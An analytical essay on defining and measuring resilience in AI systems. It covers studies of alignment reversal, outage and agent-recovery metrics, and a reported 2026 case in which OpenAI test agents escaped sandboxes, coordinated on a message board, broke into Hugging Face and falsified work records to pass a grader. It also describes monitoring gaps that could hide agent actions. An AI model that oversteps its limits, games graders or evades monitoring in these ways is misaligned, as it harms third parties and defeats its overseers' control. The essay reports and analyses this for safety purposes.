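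Another of OpenAI's tests used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave agents a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These results suggest that training can make agents both more capable and more respectful of limits. But they come from OpenAI's own simulations, and the company built the second test after an attack it had failed to foresee.

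### When old behaviour returns

Developers often respond to unsafe behaviour by retraining the model, but this may not remove the behaviour permanently. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text (pretraining). Its developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe (alignment). An early study, *Language Models Resist Alignment* by Ji and colleagues (2024), found that models tend to keep, or return to, what they learned in pretraining.

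They called the first effect resistance. To test it, they trained a pretrained model on a set of examples and saved copies along the way. They compared training an earlier copy to behave like a later one with the reverse. The reverse produced a lower training loss, a measure of error, for every model and dataset they tried, so by this measure undoing alignment was easier than adding it.

They called the second effect rebound. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes it, models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when researchers then trained them on bad ones. The proposed explanation is that there is far more pretraining data than alignment data, so the pretraining data has a stronger influence.

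This resembles rebound in Woods's sense, except that the disturbance was the safety training. In Holling's bowl, safety training pushes the ball up the side, and the higher it is pushed, the faster it rolls back. The model is resilient in a way its owners do not want, like the scrubland that kept the grass from returning.

The 2024 experiments used much weaker models than today's, and the rebound tests deliberately trained models in the wrong direction. In the 2026 paper, the new examples that did the most damage were those whose desired answers differed most from the aligned model's own answers. A developer could leave such examples out of later training, but they may include the ones the model most needs.

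Suppose the hospital retrains a language model that answers patients' questions, to teach it the names of local clinics. The model might also become more likely to recommend doses of medicine, which its developer had trained it not to do. The hospital will miss this change if it tests only whether the model names the clinics correctly. It should repeat the original safety tests after every retraining, even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety.

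### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym in sandboxes (isolated environments). They ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack.

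Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

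OpenAI's reports and later press coverage give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get around internet restrictions. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of their activity. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that it does not need to stop. |
| 5 July | A shared service has failed, and responders find that it is compromised. They take it offline. |
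| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |
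| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned run remains on hold. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run. |
| 20 September | Another research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training again. |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most advanced models. |

The four potentials help show where OpenAI's defences failed. Its monitoring had produced several warnings before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. In June, responders traced the activity to the right test. The response failed when the on-call staff then let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

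After the compromise in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and removed a shared credential, but it did not correct the behaviour that training had encouraged. Less than two days after the repaired service came online, agents were on the internet again by another route. Some had trained while the first message board existed, and they built a new one.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explained that it had first seen the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

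Better anticipation might have reduced the pressure on the agents. ExploitGym's creators said that some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's investigation found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. A person who suspects that a task is impossible can tell a manager, but these agents mostly looked for another way to pass.

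### Whose adaptive capacity?

The agents showed all four potentials. They monitored their surroundings, responded when a route closed, learned from one another's discoveries and tried to anticipate how the test would grade them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which Woods would call reciprocity if people did it.

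The agents were partly wrong about what to expect. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their work because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up that check. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

The agents were highly resilient if judged only by how well they coped with disturbance. But they were trying to pass a test, and that goal did not include protecting other people's computers. OpenAI thought they attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, while Wijk and colleagues thought they did so mainly to learn how the grader worked. Either way, greater adaptive capacity helped them do more damage.

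The online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes an agent that, unlike some of the others, judged another agent's conduct malicious and refused to take part. Recognizing when to stop is also a form of adaptation, but only if an agent does it reliably.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and described those agents as often unreliable, so the counts are estimates. OpenAI's own account broadly matches their findings.

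Hugging Face had to adapt without knowing who was attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to IT Brief Australia, Hugging Face's analysis agents worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. The company closed the routes the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The analysis agents were also adapting to a threat, but for the organization that needed protection.

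This recovery took people away from other work. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten* (2026) reports the state's allegation that Hugging Face's entire security team spent two weeks on the incident. Courts have not tested the claim. If it is true, OpenAI's test used up another company's capacity to deal with any other problem.

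OpenAI itself adapted late but extensively. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off much of its research environment from the internet. It later expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, and estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but an alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had dismissed a relevant alert in June.

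A more important change is that staff now have to justify continuing an activity after the most serious alerts. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

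The September incident tested these arrangements. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. That would be at least twice as long as the new rules seem to allow. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and points to its published investigation and stronger monitoring.

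Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This was a good use of adaptive agents because OpenAI had authorized the search and could fix what they found.

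METR and Redwood Research, a second safety organization, announced on 22 October that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organization had verified the fixes.

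### Which adaptations need permission first?

The cases above suggest that an agent should have to ask permission before any adaptation that would give it new powers, change the model or weaken people's ability to stop it. If it never has to ask, a small fault in its goals can grow into a large incident, but having to ask before every change of plan would make it of little use.

| Kind of adaptation | Permission | Cost in speed |
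|---|---|---|
| Trying another method with tools and data the agent may already use | None beyond the original task | Almost none |
| Stopping, or switching to a prepared fallback | Given in advance, after people have checked that the fallback is safe | No wait, though the service may be slower |
| Getting past a refusal, gaining new access or communicating with other agents in a new way | A person must agree first | Minutes or hours |
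| Retraining the model | A person must agree after repeating the earlier safety tests | Possibly days or weeks |
| Restarting after a safety stop | Someone who understands what went wrong must agree | Possibly weeks |
| Changing its own monitoring, limits or records | Never available to the agent | People must make any changes themselves |

Technical barriers have to enforce these rules, because the July agents knew they were exceeding their tasks and continued anyway. The people who give permission also need the authority and time to refuse it.

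OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the money and time involved. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. The August pause delayed some training by two weeks, and the September one lasted 11 days. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of the July investigation at $4 million to $15 million. Much of this went towards repairing safeguards after they had failed, so a company that set clear limits from the start might spend less.

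Delay can also help attackers. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly 150 an hour. If a defensive agent had to wait 30 minutes for permission to cancel a stolen password, the attackers could take about 70 more actions at that rate. Hugging Face could reasonably authorize its defensive agents in advance to cancel passwords or disconnect machines on its own network, because staff can reverse these steps. It should not let them break into computers the attackers are using, which may belong to someone else.

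Approving actions in advance can also remove much of the delay in ordinary work. Suppose the hospital's agent makes 20 requests a night and waits six minutes for each answer, or two hours in total. If managers find that 16 of the requests are routine and approve those kinds of action beforehand, the wait falls to 24 minutes. The other four will include the situations nobody expected, where a quick adaptation might be most valuable and a wrong one most harmful. Someone has to be awake to review those requests, understand them and be free to refuse them.

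## What studies of AI resilience have measured

Researchers have begun to publish figures on how well AI systems cope when something goes wrong, but they use "resilience" for quantities as different as the days between ChatGPT failures and the number of apples left on a simulated tree.

### Counting outages

In an early study, *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) used incident reports from OpenAI's public status page for 1 May to 21 October 2024. They counted 91 failures and assigned each to one of five parts of the system: data, model, computing, software or people. They calculated the mean time between failures by dividing the length of the period by the number of failures. ChatGPT's software had 17 failures in 173 days, or about one every 10 days. The most common cause was a surge in demand.

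The result depends on how the researchers categorized the incidents, and they had to infer the categories from outside the company. Besides the 17 software failures, they listed nine ChatGPT failures under computing and one under data. The category doesn't matter to someone who can't open ChatGPT, and counting all 27 failures shortens the average gap to 6.4 days. The published failure rate for ChatGPT's software is also wrong. The table lists 9.8 failures per day, but 17 failures in 173 days is about 0.098 per day, so the figure must be per 100 days.

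The recovery times are even less informative, because the researchers rounded them to whole days and most came to zero. Suppose two services each fail 17 times, and one takes 5 minutes to recover each time and the other takes 11 hours. Their total downtimes are 85 minutes and 187 hours, but both recovery times would round to 0 days. Mishra and colleagues also proposed an "AI Resilience Index", the recovery rate divided by the frequency of failures, but it can't be calculated from these rounded figures.

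ChatGPT's failure rate started high and then levelled off. The researchers compared this to the "infant mortality" of new machines, though they called the comparison purely suggestive. The analogy is weak because ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, so the start of the graph may only reflect when the researchers began counting.

Mishra and colleagues define downtime to include periods when an AI system gives incorrect answers. But the status page mainly listed errors and outages that OpenAI had noticed, so it probably missed silent degradation. The study therefore measured reliability and, very roughly, rebound. The figures are now mostly of historical interest, but anyone could repeat the method using recovery times measured in minutes.

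### Recovering from an agent's own mistakes

An AI agent can also go wrong while its service is running normally. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, include a measure called Multi-step Task Resilience (MTR):

MTR = (number of tasks in which the agent recovered by itself ÷ total number of multi-step tasks) × 100

A measure of recovery is credited to AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*. They count a recovery when the task begins with an error or ambiguity, the agent corrects it without human help, and the final result is successful. The errors they track are misreading an ambiguous request, failing at an intermediate step, getting an error from a tool, and losing track of earlier information.

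The denominator includes tasks in which nothing went wrong, which produces strange scores. Suppose three agents each book 100 follow-up appointments at the invented hospital, and any task with an error fails unless the agent recovers.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Tasks in which the agent recovered | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| MTR | 9% | 30% | 0% |
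| Recoveries as a share of tasks with an error | 90% | 50% | Undefined |
| Appointments booked correctly | 99 | 70 | 100 |

MTR ranks the agents in the reverse order of their success. Agent B ranks first because it makes many mistakes, and Agent C gets the lowest possible score because it makes none. Training an agent to raise its MTR could produce one that makes harmless mistakes and then corrects them.

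Dividing by the number of tasks with an error ranks Agent A above Agent B, which is more sensible. But this version gives no score for Agent C, and Agent A's 90% comes from only ten cases, so one more failure would have made it 80%. The hospital would learn most from seeing all the counts.

AlShikh and colleagues at the AI company Writer simulated results for four designs of agent across 3,000 tasks in areas such as healthcare and law, without having any agent do the tasks. They reported MTR scores between 23.3% and 28.8%. They generated the results at random from distributions whose averages they chose after reading the literature and consulting experts, so their finding that a "hybrid" design recovered most often reflects their own assumptions. They acknowledge that the framework still needs testing with real agents.

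Lassiter and Bent introduce MTR alongside a definition of resilience as withstanding, adapting to and recovering from disruptive events. But an agent can score well on MTR without facing a disruptive event. For example, the hospital's agent might read 3/4 as 4 March when the doctor meant 3 April, notice that 4 March has already passed, and correct the booking. It already had everything it needed and only had to check its own work. If the booking system goes down, checking its work won't help, because the agent hasn't made a mistake. It has to wait, book another way or tell someone.

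MTR does not cleanly separate the agent's own mistakes from outside faults, because a tool may return an error either when the agent misuses it or when the tool is broken. The compendium has a better measure of how agents handle outside faults, called "fault robustness". Testers run the same tasks with and without deliberate faults, such as tools that stop responding, and divide the success rate with faults by the rate without them.

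Suppose Agent A's successes fall from 99 to 50 when the booking system keeps timing out, while Agent B's fall only from 70 to 63. The fault ratio, which divides successes with the fault by successes without it, is about 0.51 for Agent A and 0.9 for Agent B. Agent B copes better with a faulty booking system, even though Agent A is much better at correcting its own mistakes. MTR measures a narrow kind of rebound, and the fault ratio measures robustness to the faults that testers chose.

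### Robots in simulated homes

Simulations let researchers disturb many agents in the same way and watch how each one recovers. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods of controlling robots on 400 household tasks, such as finding and moving objects. The researchers changed the robots' physical surroundings, the objects and the wording of instructions, and took three main measurements:

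- Recovery cost is the extra planning, movement and risk between the moment a robot leaves its normal course and the moment it returns, relative to the work that remained.
- Stability shows how much a small change in the instructions or conditions disrupts the robot's progress. A lower score is better.
- Stress capacity is the highest level of disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance stays acceptable.

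Methods with similar success rates differed widely in recovery cost. Reflexion and CoPAL completed 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. A robot that wanders through every room before fetching a patient's medicine still succeeds, but it uses more time and battery and has more chances to knock something over.

Recovery cost can also be misleading on its own. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost but completed only 38.5% of tasks. No method was best on every measure, and improving performance on one measure often worsened it on another. When the researchers modified a robot's control system to cope better with high stress, its average task completion rose from 83% to 92%, but its recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6.

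The definition of stress capacity can allow good results elsewhere to make up for poor safety, a trade-off that a hospital might not accept. The researchers compare five results (task progress, completion of the task's parts, recovery cost, stability and safety) with minimum standards. A ratio of 1 means that a result just meets its standard. They average the lowest few ratios and count performance as acceptable if the average is at least 1. If they averaged the lowest two, a robot with a safety ratio of 0.8 (25% more violations than the limit allows) and a next-lowest ratio of 1.3 would pass with an average of 1.05. The same robot would fail under Trapp's definition, which puts safety first.

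The researchers took their concepts from Woods and call stress capacity a measure of "graceful extensibility". But they describe it as performance that declines gracefully and predictably as stress increases, which is closer to graceful degradation. The robots faced disturbances that the testers had already defined and ranked by severity. The researchers measured rebound and robustness but left out sustained adaptability because it is harder to observe during a single task. They also leave for future work whether a robot's results in simulation predict how it would behave in a real home.

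### Groups that share a resource

One agent can cope well by taking what others need, so some researchers measure the resilience of a whole group. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents based on GPT-4. The groups played a computer game in which each player tries to gather as many apples as possible from six trees. The apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left, and a tree disappears permanently if someone takes its last apple.

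The researchers added a bot that harvested greedily throughout the game. They also removed apples one, two or three times per game, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removing each apple. These shocks spared trees with only one apple left. Every group went through all nine combinations, from mildest to harshest. Only some groups could communicate during play.

The resilience score combines the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, how equally the players ate and how long they waited between apples. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the group did as well as an undisturbed baseline, but the printed formula doesn't give this result. In a 250-step game with a shock at step 50 and the lowest point at step 100, an undisturbed run would score about 100. Dividing each phase's total by the phase's length gives 1, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

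People scored higher than the AI agents at every level of disruption. The AI agents did much worse as the shocks became harsher, especially when they couldn't communicate, and they usually exhausted the apples. The researchers then gave people a game four times as long in which apples grew back more slowly. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine versions of this game and kept about 60% of the trees. The AI agents did not play the longer game because they had already exhausted the apples within 250 steps in the earlier one.

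Part of the difference may come from ordinary skill at the game. The researchers compared every group with the same baseline, the median of all the groups' results without a shock. Suppose the baseline is 20 apples. One group normally keeps 30 and falls to 20 after a shock, so it scores 1 for apples. Another normally keeps 16 and still has 16 after the shock, so it scores 0.8. The first group scores higher even though it lost a third of its apples and the second lost none. This score is reasonable for finding out which group ends up with more apples, but it doesn't isolate how well a group withstands a shock.

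The main paper does not give the number of human participants, and the researchers averaged only five games per group for the baseline. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the gap between people and AI may have changed. The study tested robustness and rebound. The nine consecutive games were not a clear test of sustained adaptability because they all used the same kinds of disruption, so players could improve through practice alone.

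### People whose AI adviser becomes unreliable

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) examines how much of their performance people retain when an AI's advice gets worse. Liu used only existing data, reanalysing five public studies with 1,074 participants in total.

The clearest case is a chess study in which 100 participants each chose moves in 30 positions with advice from an AI. For one group, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth position. Good moves made up 69.6% of this group's choices in the ten positions before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five.

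Liu divides each of the two later results by the earlier one, which gives 30% and 47%. On average, the players kept about 38.5% of their earlier performance. Like the resilience triangle, this score reflects both how far performance fell and how long it stayed low. Of the 48 players whose starting performance was high enough to analyse individually, only four got back to 90% of it.

The comparison sets a high baseline because the players' earlier performance included help from a good AI. Suppose someone finds a good move 45% of the time alone and 70% of the time with good advice. If she ignores the AI as soon as it becomes unreliable, she scores 45%, which is 64% of her earlier level. Her score falls only because she has lost the good advice. Some of the fall in the chess study may have the same cause. To separate this loss from the harm done by bad advice, a researcher would also compare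 players' final moves with the ones they would have chosen alone.

Liu makes this kind of comparison in the other studies, where people answered before and after seeing the advice. These are the results for cases in which the AI was wrong:

| Task | Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after wrong advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 points |
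| Diagnosing skin conditions | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 points |

The dermatology participants averaged 15.5 years of experience in the field, which may have helped them resist bad advice. But the difference in tasks could also explain the smaller loss.

The trip-planning study shows why it matters what people answer before they see any advice. Across its six versions, the share of correct final answers after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1%, but most of that difference existed before people saw the advice. Someone who looked only at the final answers could conclude that the AI had misled people badly in the harder versions. Similarly, a hospital that recorded only its radiologists' final decisions could blame the scan tool for errors caused by difficult cases.

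People can also resist bad advice by distrusting all advice. In the art study, those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Someone who always ignored the AI would never be misled by it but would also get no help from it, so Liu recommends reporting performance both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

In the remaining study, some of the 249 participants received a tutorial before a second set of logic problems. Among those who had misjudged their performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial made no clear difference to how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Teaching radiologists to judge their own ability better may therefore not be enough to protect patients from a faulty tool.

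Liu examined these data while developing his method, so they aren't an independent test of it. The art and dermatology participants each saw only five misleading answers, and the chess players had only ten positions in which to adapt. The chess study tested robustness and the beginning of rebound, while the others tested robustness to wrong advice.

### What each kind of study can show

The studies are hard to compare directly because each protects something different, such as uptime, household tasks, shared apples or correct decisions. Their designs also support different kinds of conclusion:

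| Design | Source of the disturbances | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime records | Normal operation | How often a service fails and how long repairs take | Wrong answers, and the effect on users |
| Results generated from assumptions | The researchers' chosen distributions | How a formula behaves | How any real agent performs |
| Simulations with working agents | The testers' list | How different agents handle the same disturbance | Whether the differences hold outside the simulation |
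| Experiments with people | The testers' plan | Whether people notice trouble, resist it and learn | How they would act over months, with colleagues and real consequences |

A hospital could combine several of these. It could use uptime records to decide how many hours of paper charting to prepare for, and run an experiment to test whether its radiologists notice false rankings. It still would not know whether the emergency department could spare a doctor on a night when both problems occurred.

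Field research could examine such connections, but none of these studies followed staff using a deployed AI system through ordinary weeks and real incidents, as the SNAFUcatchers researchers did with engineers at internet companies. Observers in a radiology department could record when staff override the scan tool, whom they call for help and which other work they postpone. Because they would have less control over events than laboratory researchers do, they might need to observe several hospitals to find out which adjustments help.

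### Can anyone test for surprise?

Like banks' scenario tests, most of these studies covered only disturbances that somebody had imagined. The clearest example is the test of simulated robots, which used a stress scale that ends at 1, the worst disturbance in the test. An event of a completely different kind can't be placed on that scale.

However, an event that the tester planned can still surprise the person or system under test. The chess players had received mostly good advice for 20 positions when the AI suddenly became unreliable. If nobody had warned them, the change surprised them. The first loss of apples may have surprised players too, but a group that finished all nine games had been through 18 such shocks.

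Graceful extensibility also requires room to respond in a new way. The chess players had none because they could only choose a move. The apple players had more freedom, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that those who could talk may have worked together to keep the greedy bot away from the apples. That would be a new kind of response, but the researchers inferred it from slightly less equal harvests and did not measure it directly.

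The outages at OpenAI were the only disturbances that researchers hadn't chosen. Some may have surprised the company's engineers, but a status page doesn't record what the engineers expected or how they improvised. So although a few of these studies probably included real surprises, none measured graceful extensibility.

Testers could better measure how a system handles surprises by keeping some kinds of disturbance secret from the people who build and train it. Suppose a hospital's booking agent handles 95% of the disturbances its developers knew about, such as slow servers and missing records, but only 60% of those an independent team invented. The gap would suggest that much of the agent's apparent resilience came from preparation for known disturbances. The test would still cover only what the independent team could imagine, and each secret disturbance could surprise the developers only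 once.

A test of graceful extensibility would also have to let participants choose how to respond. The hospital might tell its agent and staff to make sure urgent patients get appointments, then disable the booking system without warning. Assessors would count the patients who got appointments and check what other work had suffered. They would need firm limits on what the agent could access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also found responses that their testers had not planned for, including breaking into Hugging Face.

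The strongest test would be to predict which hospitals will cope best with real surprises, then see whether they do. Researchers could check the Resilience Assessment Grid the same way. If each hospital had two serious surprises a year, a study of 20 hospitals would record about 40 in its first year. The comparison would be rough because the events would differ in severity.

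## What a precise working definition for AI must specify

Researchers who want to predict which of 20 hospitals will cope best with surprises must first agree on what counts as coping. Ecologists, geographers and engineers faced this problem before AI researchers did, and each group solved part of it.

### Resilience of what, to what, for whom

In *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001), Carpenter, Walker and colleagues argued that anyone assessing resilience has to specify "of what to what", meaning which state of the system and which disturbances. For lakes in the Great Lakes region, they chose clear water as the state and a short-term rise in phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae, as the disturbance.

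Their other example, the sheep country of western New South Wales, Australia, shows how much depends on the first choice. Shrubs had crowded out the grass and wool prices had fallen, so many farmers gave up. Others switched to goats, which also eat shrubs and had become worth more than sheep. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the region was probably resilient as grazing land, but not as a producer of wool.

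This formula leaves out who benefits. Meerow and Newell (2016), in *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?*, took up the question "for whom", which other scholars had already raised, and illustrated it with two hypothetical plans for new green space in Los Angeles. One plan would reduce flooding by building where the flood risk was highest, and the other would give more people access to a park by building where parks were scarcest. When Meerow and Newell mapped both priorities by neighbourhood, areas that ranked high on one map tended to rank low on the other. Planners could claim that either plan would make the city more resilient, but the two would help different residents. A roundtable published by The Nature of Cities therefore added a fourth question, "decided by whom?"

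Work on AI has mostly left these social questions aside. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues wrote that no AI system can count as resilient if people fundamentally mistrust it or nobody is responsible for it. They then narrowed their survey to technical matters and combined several NIST definitions into one. By this definition, a resilient system reduces the size, impact or duration of disruptions, whether known or unknown. It prepares for them, keeps essential capabilities going, in a degraded state if necessary, and recovers fully in a time "consistent with mission needs".

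That definition usefully includes both reduced service and a time limit, but it doesn't specify which capabilities are essential or whose mission it refers to. The supplier of the invented hospital's scan tool might see its mission as keeping the software running, while the hospital's mission is to diagnose patients.

Sen and Dasgupta's chapter *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) covers AI that runs on or near devices such as sensors and vehicles. It defines resilience as the ability to "maintain critical functionality and bounded performance degradation" under accidental faults and deliberate attacks, and distinguishes it from reliability and fault tolerance.

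"Bounded" is a good addition, but the definition doesn't specify the bound, a time limit, who benefits or who may change the system. Sen and Dasgupta include retraining a degraded model among the ways a system can heal itself "without external intervention". Since retraining can weaken a model's earlier safety training, a hospital would want to know who had agreed to it.

Systems engineers have produced the most detailed specifications. *System Resilience*, an online handbook entry by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, defines resilience as the ability to provide "required capability" when facing adversity. It lists 12 kinds of information that a resilience requirement often contains, including the capability, how to measure it, the adversities, the timeframe, and the effect on other systems if this one fails. The list does not include the people who benefit or those with authority to change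 the system. *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), the draft of an international standard that ISO/IEC published in 2026, uses almost the same definition.

### Nine things to specify

The nine-part definition developed here is new, not an established standard. It combines the work above with ideas from safety research and bank regulation.

A definition must first specify the boundary of the system. Suppose the scan tool produces a false ranking and the radiologists sort the queue by hand. The system has adapted if it includes the radiologists, but if it consists only of the tool, it has failed and someone else has rescued it. The supplier and the hospital could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about which description is right. Brtis and colleagues count including people in a system as one technique for making it resilient, which favours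 the wider boundary as long as the hospital keeps enough radiologists.

The definition must next specify the protected function and its beneficiaries. The function should be the result people need, such as timely readings of urgent scans, because a hospital can get that result with or without the tool. Naming the beneficiaries prevents a good average from hiding a badly served group. Suppose a hospital normally serves adults and children equally well, and children account for a tenth of urgent scans. If performance falls to 75% of normal for adults and 30% for children, the overall figure is 70.5%. That would meet a minimum of 70% for all patients together, even though most of the children's urgent scans were misranked or late.

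The definition must also name the disturbances, because preparing for one can make another worse. Meerow and Newell give the example of public buildings. Closing off access may protect them from a military attack, but easy access helps rescuers after a natural disaster. A claim of resilience should therefore list the disturbances tested and their severity, and separately describe any preparation for others.

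To establish what counts as coping, the definition must then specify the minimum acceptable performance and the longest time the system may spend below it. ISO/IEC's draft notes that people's requirements for a system can be different under adversity than in normal conditions, so the minimum need not be 100%. Brtis and colleagues mention similar measures, such as the maximum depth and length of an outage. The time should be counted from when performance falls, even if nobody notices until later, because otherwise a hospital could meet its limit by checking performance less often.

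Some limits must hold at all times, however well the protected function performs. Radiologists could keep up with the queue by working for 20 hours, or by sending patients' images to an outside AI service that the hospital has not approved. Setting these limits separately prevents good performance from making up for unacceptable harm.

The definition must also state who may change what, including who may stop the system. Otherwise, an agent that gets around a deliberate restriction looks just as resilient as one that gets around a fault. Slides from INCOSE (2025), a professional body for systems engineers, list how control is divided between people and automation as something engineers can specify and test. Brtis and colleagues describe a useful aid, the "neutral state", in which operators can safely do nothing while they decide what to do. Showing scans in order of arrival might be a neutral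 state on a quiet night, but not when the queue is already long.

After a disturbance, the system may return to its old state or move to a new one, and the old state isn't always worth restoring. For example, if an update breaks a ranking that already worked poorly for children, going back to the previous version restores the earlier fault. ISO/IEC's draft refers to restoring capability to "an agreed state", and it defines "forward recovery" as reaching a new state in which the system can do its job. Someone has to agree to that state, so the definition should name who can approve it.

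A system can also appear resilient because others bear the burden of keeping it going. Carpenter and colleagues describe regions that survive a drought only because the state sends supplies. If the state supports many such regions, its own resilience may be in doubt. The burden can also fall on later generations. Iron axes helped early farming societies clear forest and grow more food, but once they had cleared too much, the soil could no longer recover between crops. In the hospital, the burden falls on patients whose emergency doctors leave them to help with X-rays, and on those whose routine scans are postponed until next month. These burdens may be reasonable, but the hospital should count them.

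Finally, the definition must specify what evidence is needed to show resilience. According to slides from SERC (2023), an American centre for systems engineering research, testers have to introduce adversity deliberately and measure what happens. One successful test is not enough, particularly for AI. Shelby points out that the same input may not always produce the same output, which makes tests and investigations harder to reproduce. Even ten successes in a row can mislead, because a system that fails one drill in five, independently each time, has about an 11% chance of passing all ten.

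### The definition in words and symbols

An AI system is resilient to a stated set of disturbances if it keeps a specified function at or above an agreed minimum for specified people, or restores the function to that level within an agreed time and keeps it there. It must do this within fixed limits, through changes that someone had the authority to approve, without shifting unacceptable burdens to others, and end in a state that the responsible people accept. A claim of resilience needs evidence for each of these conditions.

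The part about performance can be written as a condition on Q(t), the curve that shows performance over time as a percentage of normal. The model for this is Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, which deals with machines such as driverless cars and delivery drones. A driverless car may occasionally drift out of its lane. Chen and colleagues wanted a rule that would allow this if the car returned quickly and then stayed in its lane. They wrote it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time:

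¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

Here φ is the requirement, such as staying in the lane. The formula means that φ may be false at first, but within time α it must become true and then stay true for at least time β.

Simpler rules do not work as well as Chen and colleagues' rule, which counts only the first recovery. "φ is always true" would fail a car for one brief drift, and "φ is eventually true" would accept a car that returned to its lane for a second and left again. Requiring φ to become true at some point within α and then stay true for β is closer, but it would allow several failed recoveries before the successful one.

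For the hospital, let m be the minimum performance. Each time Q(t) falls below m, let r be the time until it is back at m, and let h be the time it then stays at or above m. For every named group and every stated disturbance, the condition is

r ≤ α and h ≥ β, each time Q(t) falls below m

L(t) is true at every time t

where L(t) means that the system is within all its fixed limits. The curve cannot show whether the right person approved a change, whether the final state is acceptable, or who bore the costs. People have to check those separately.

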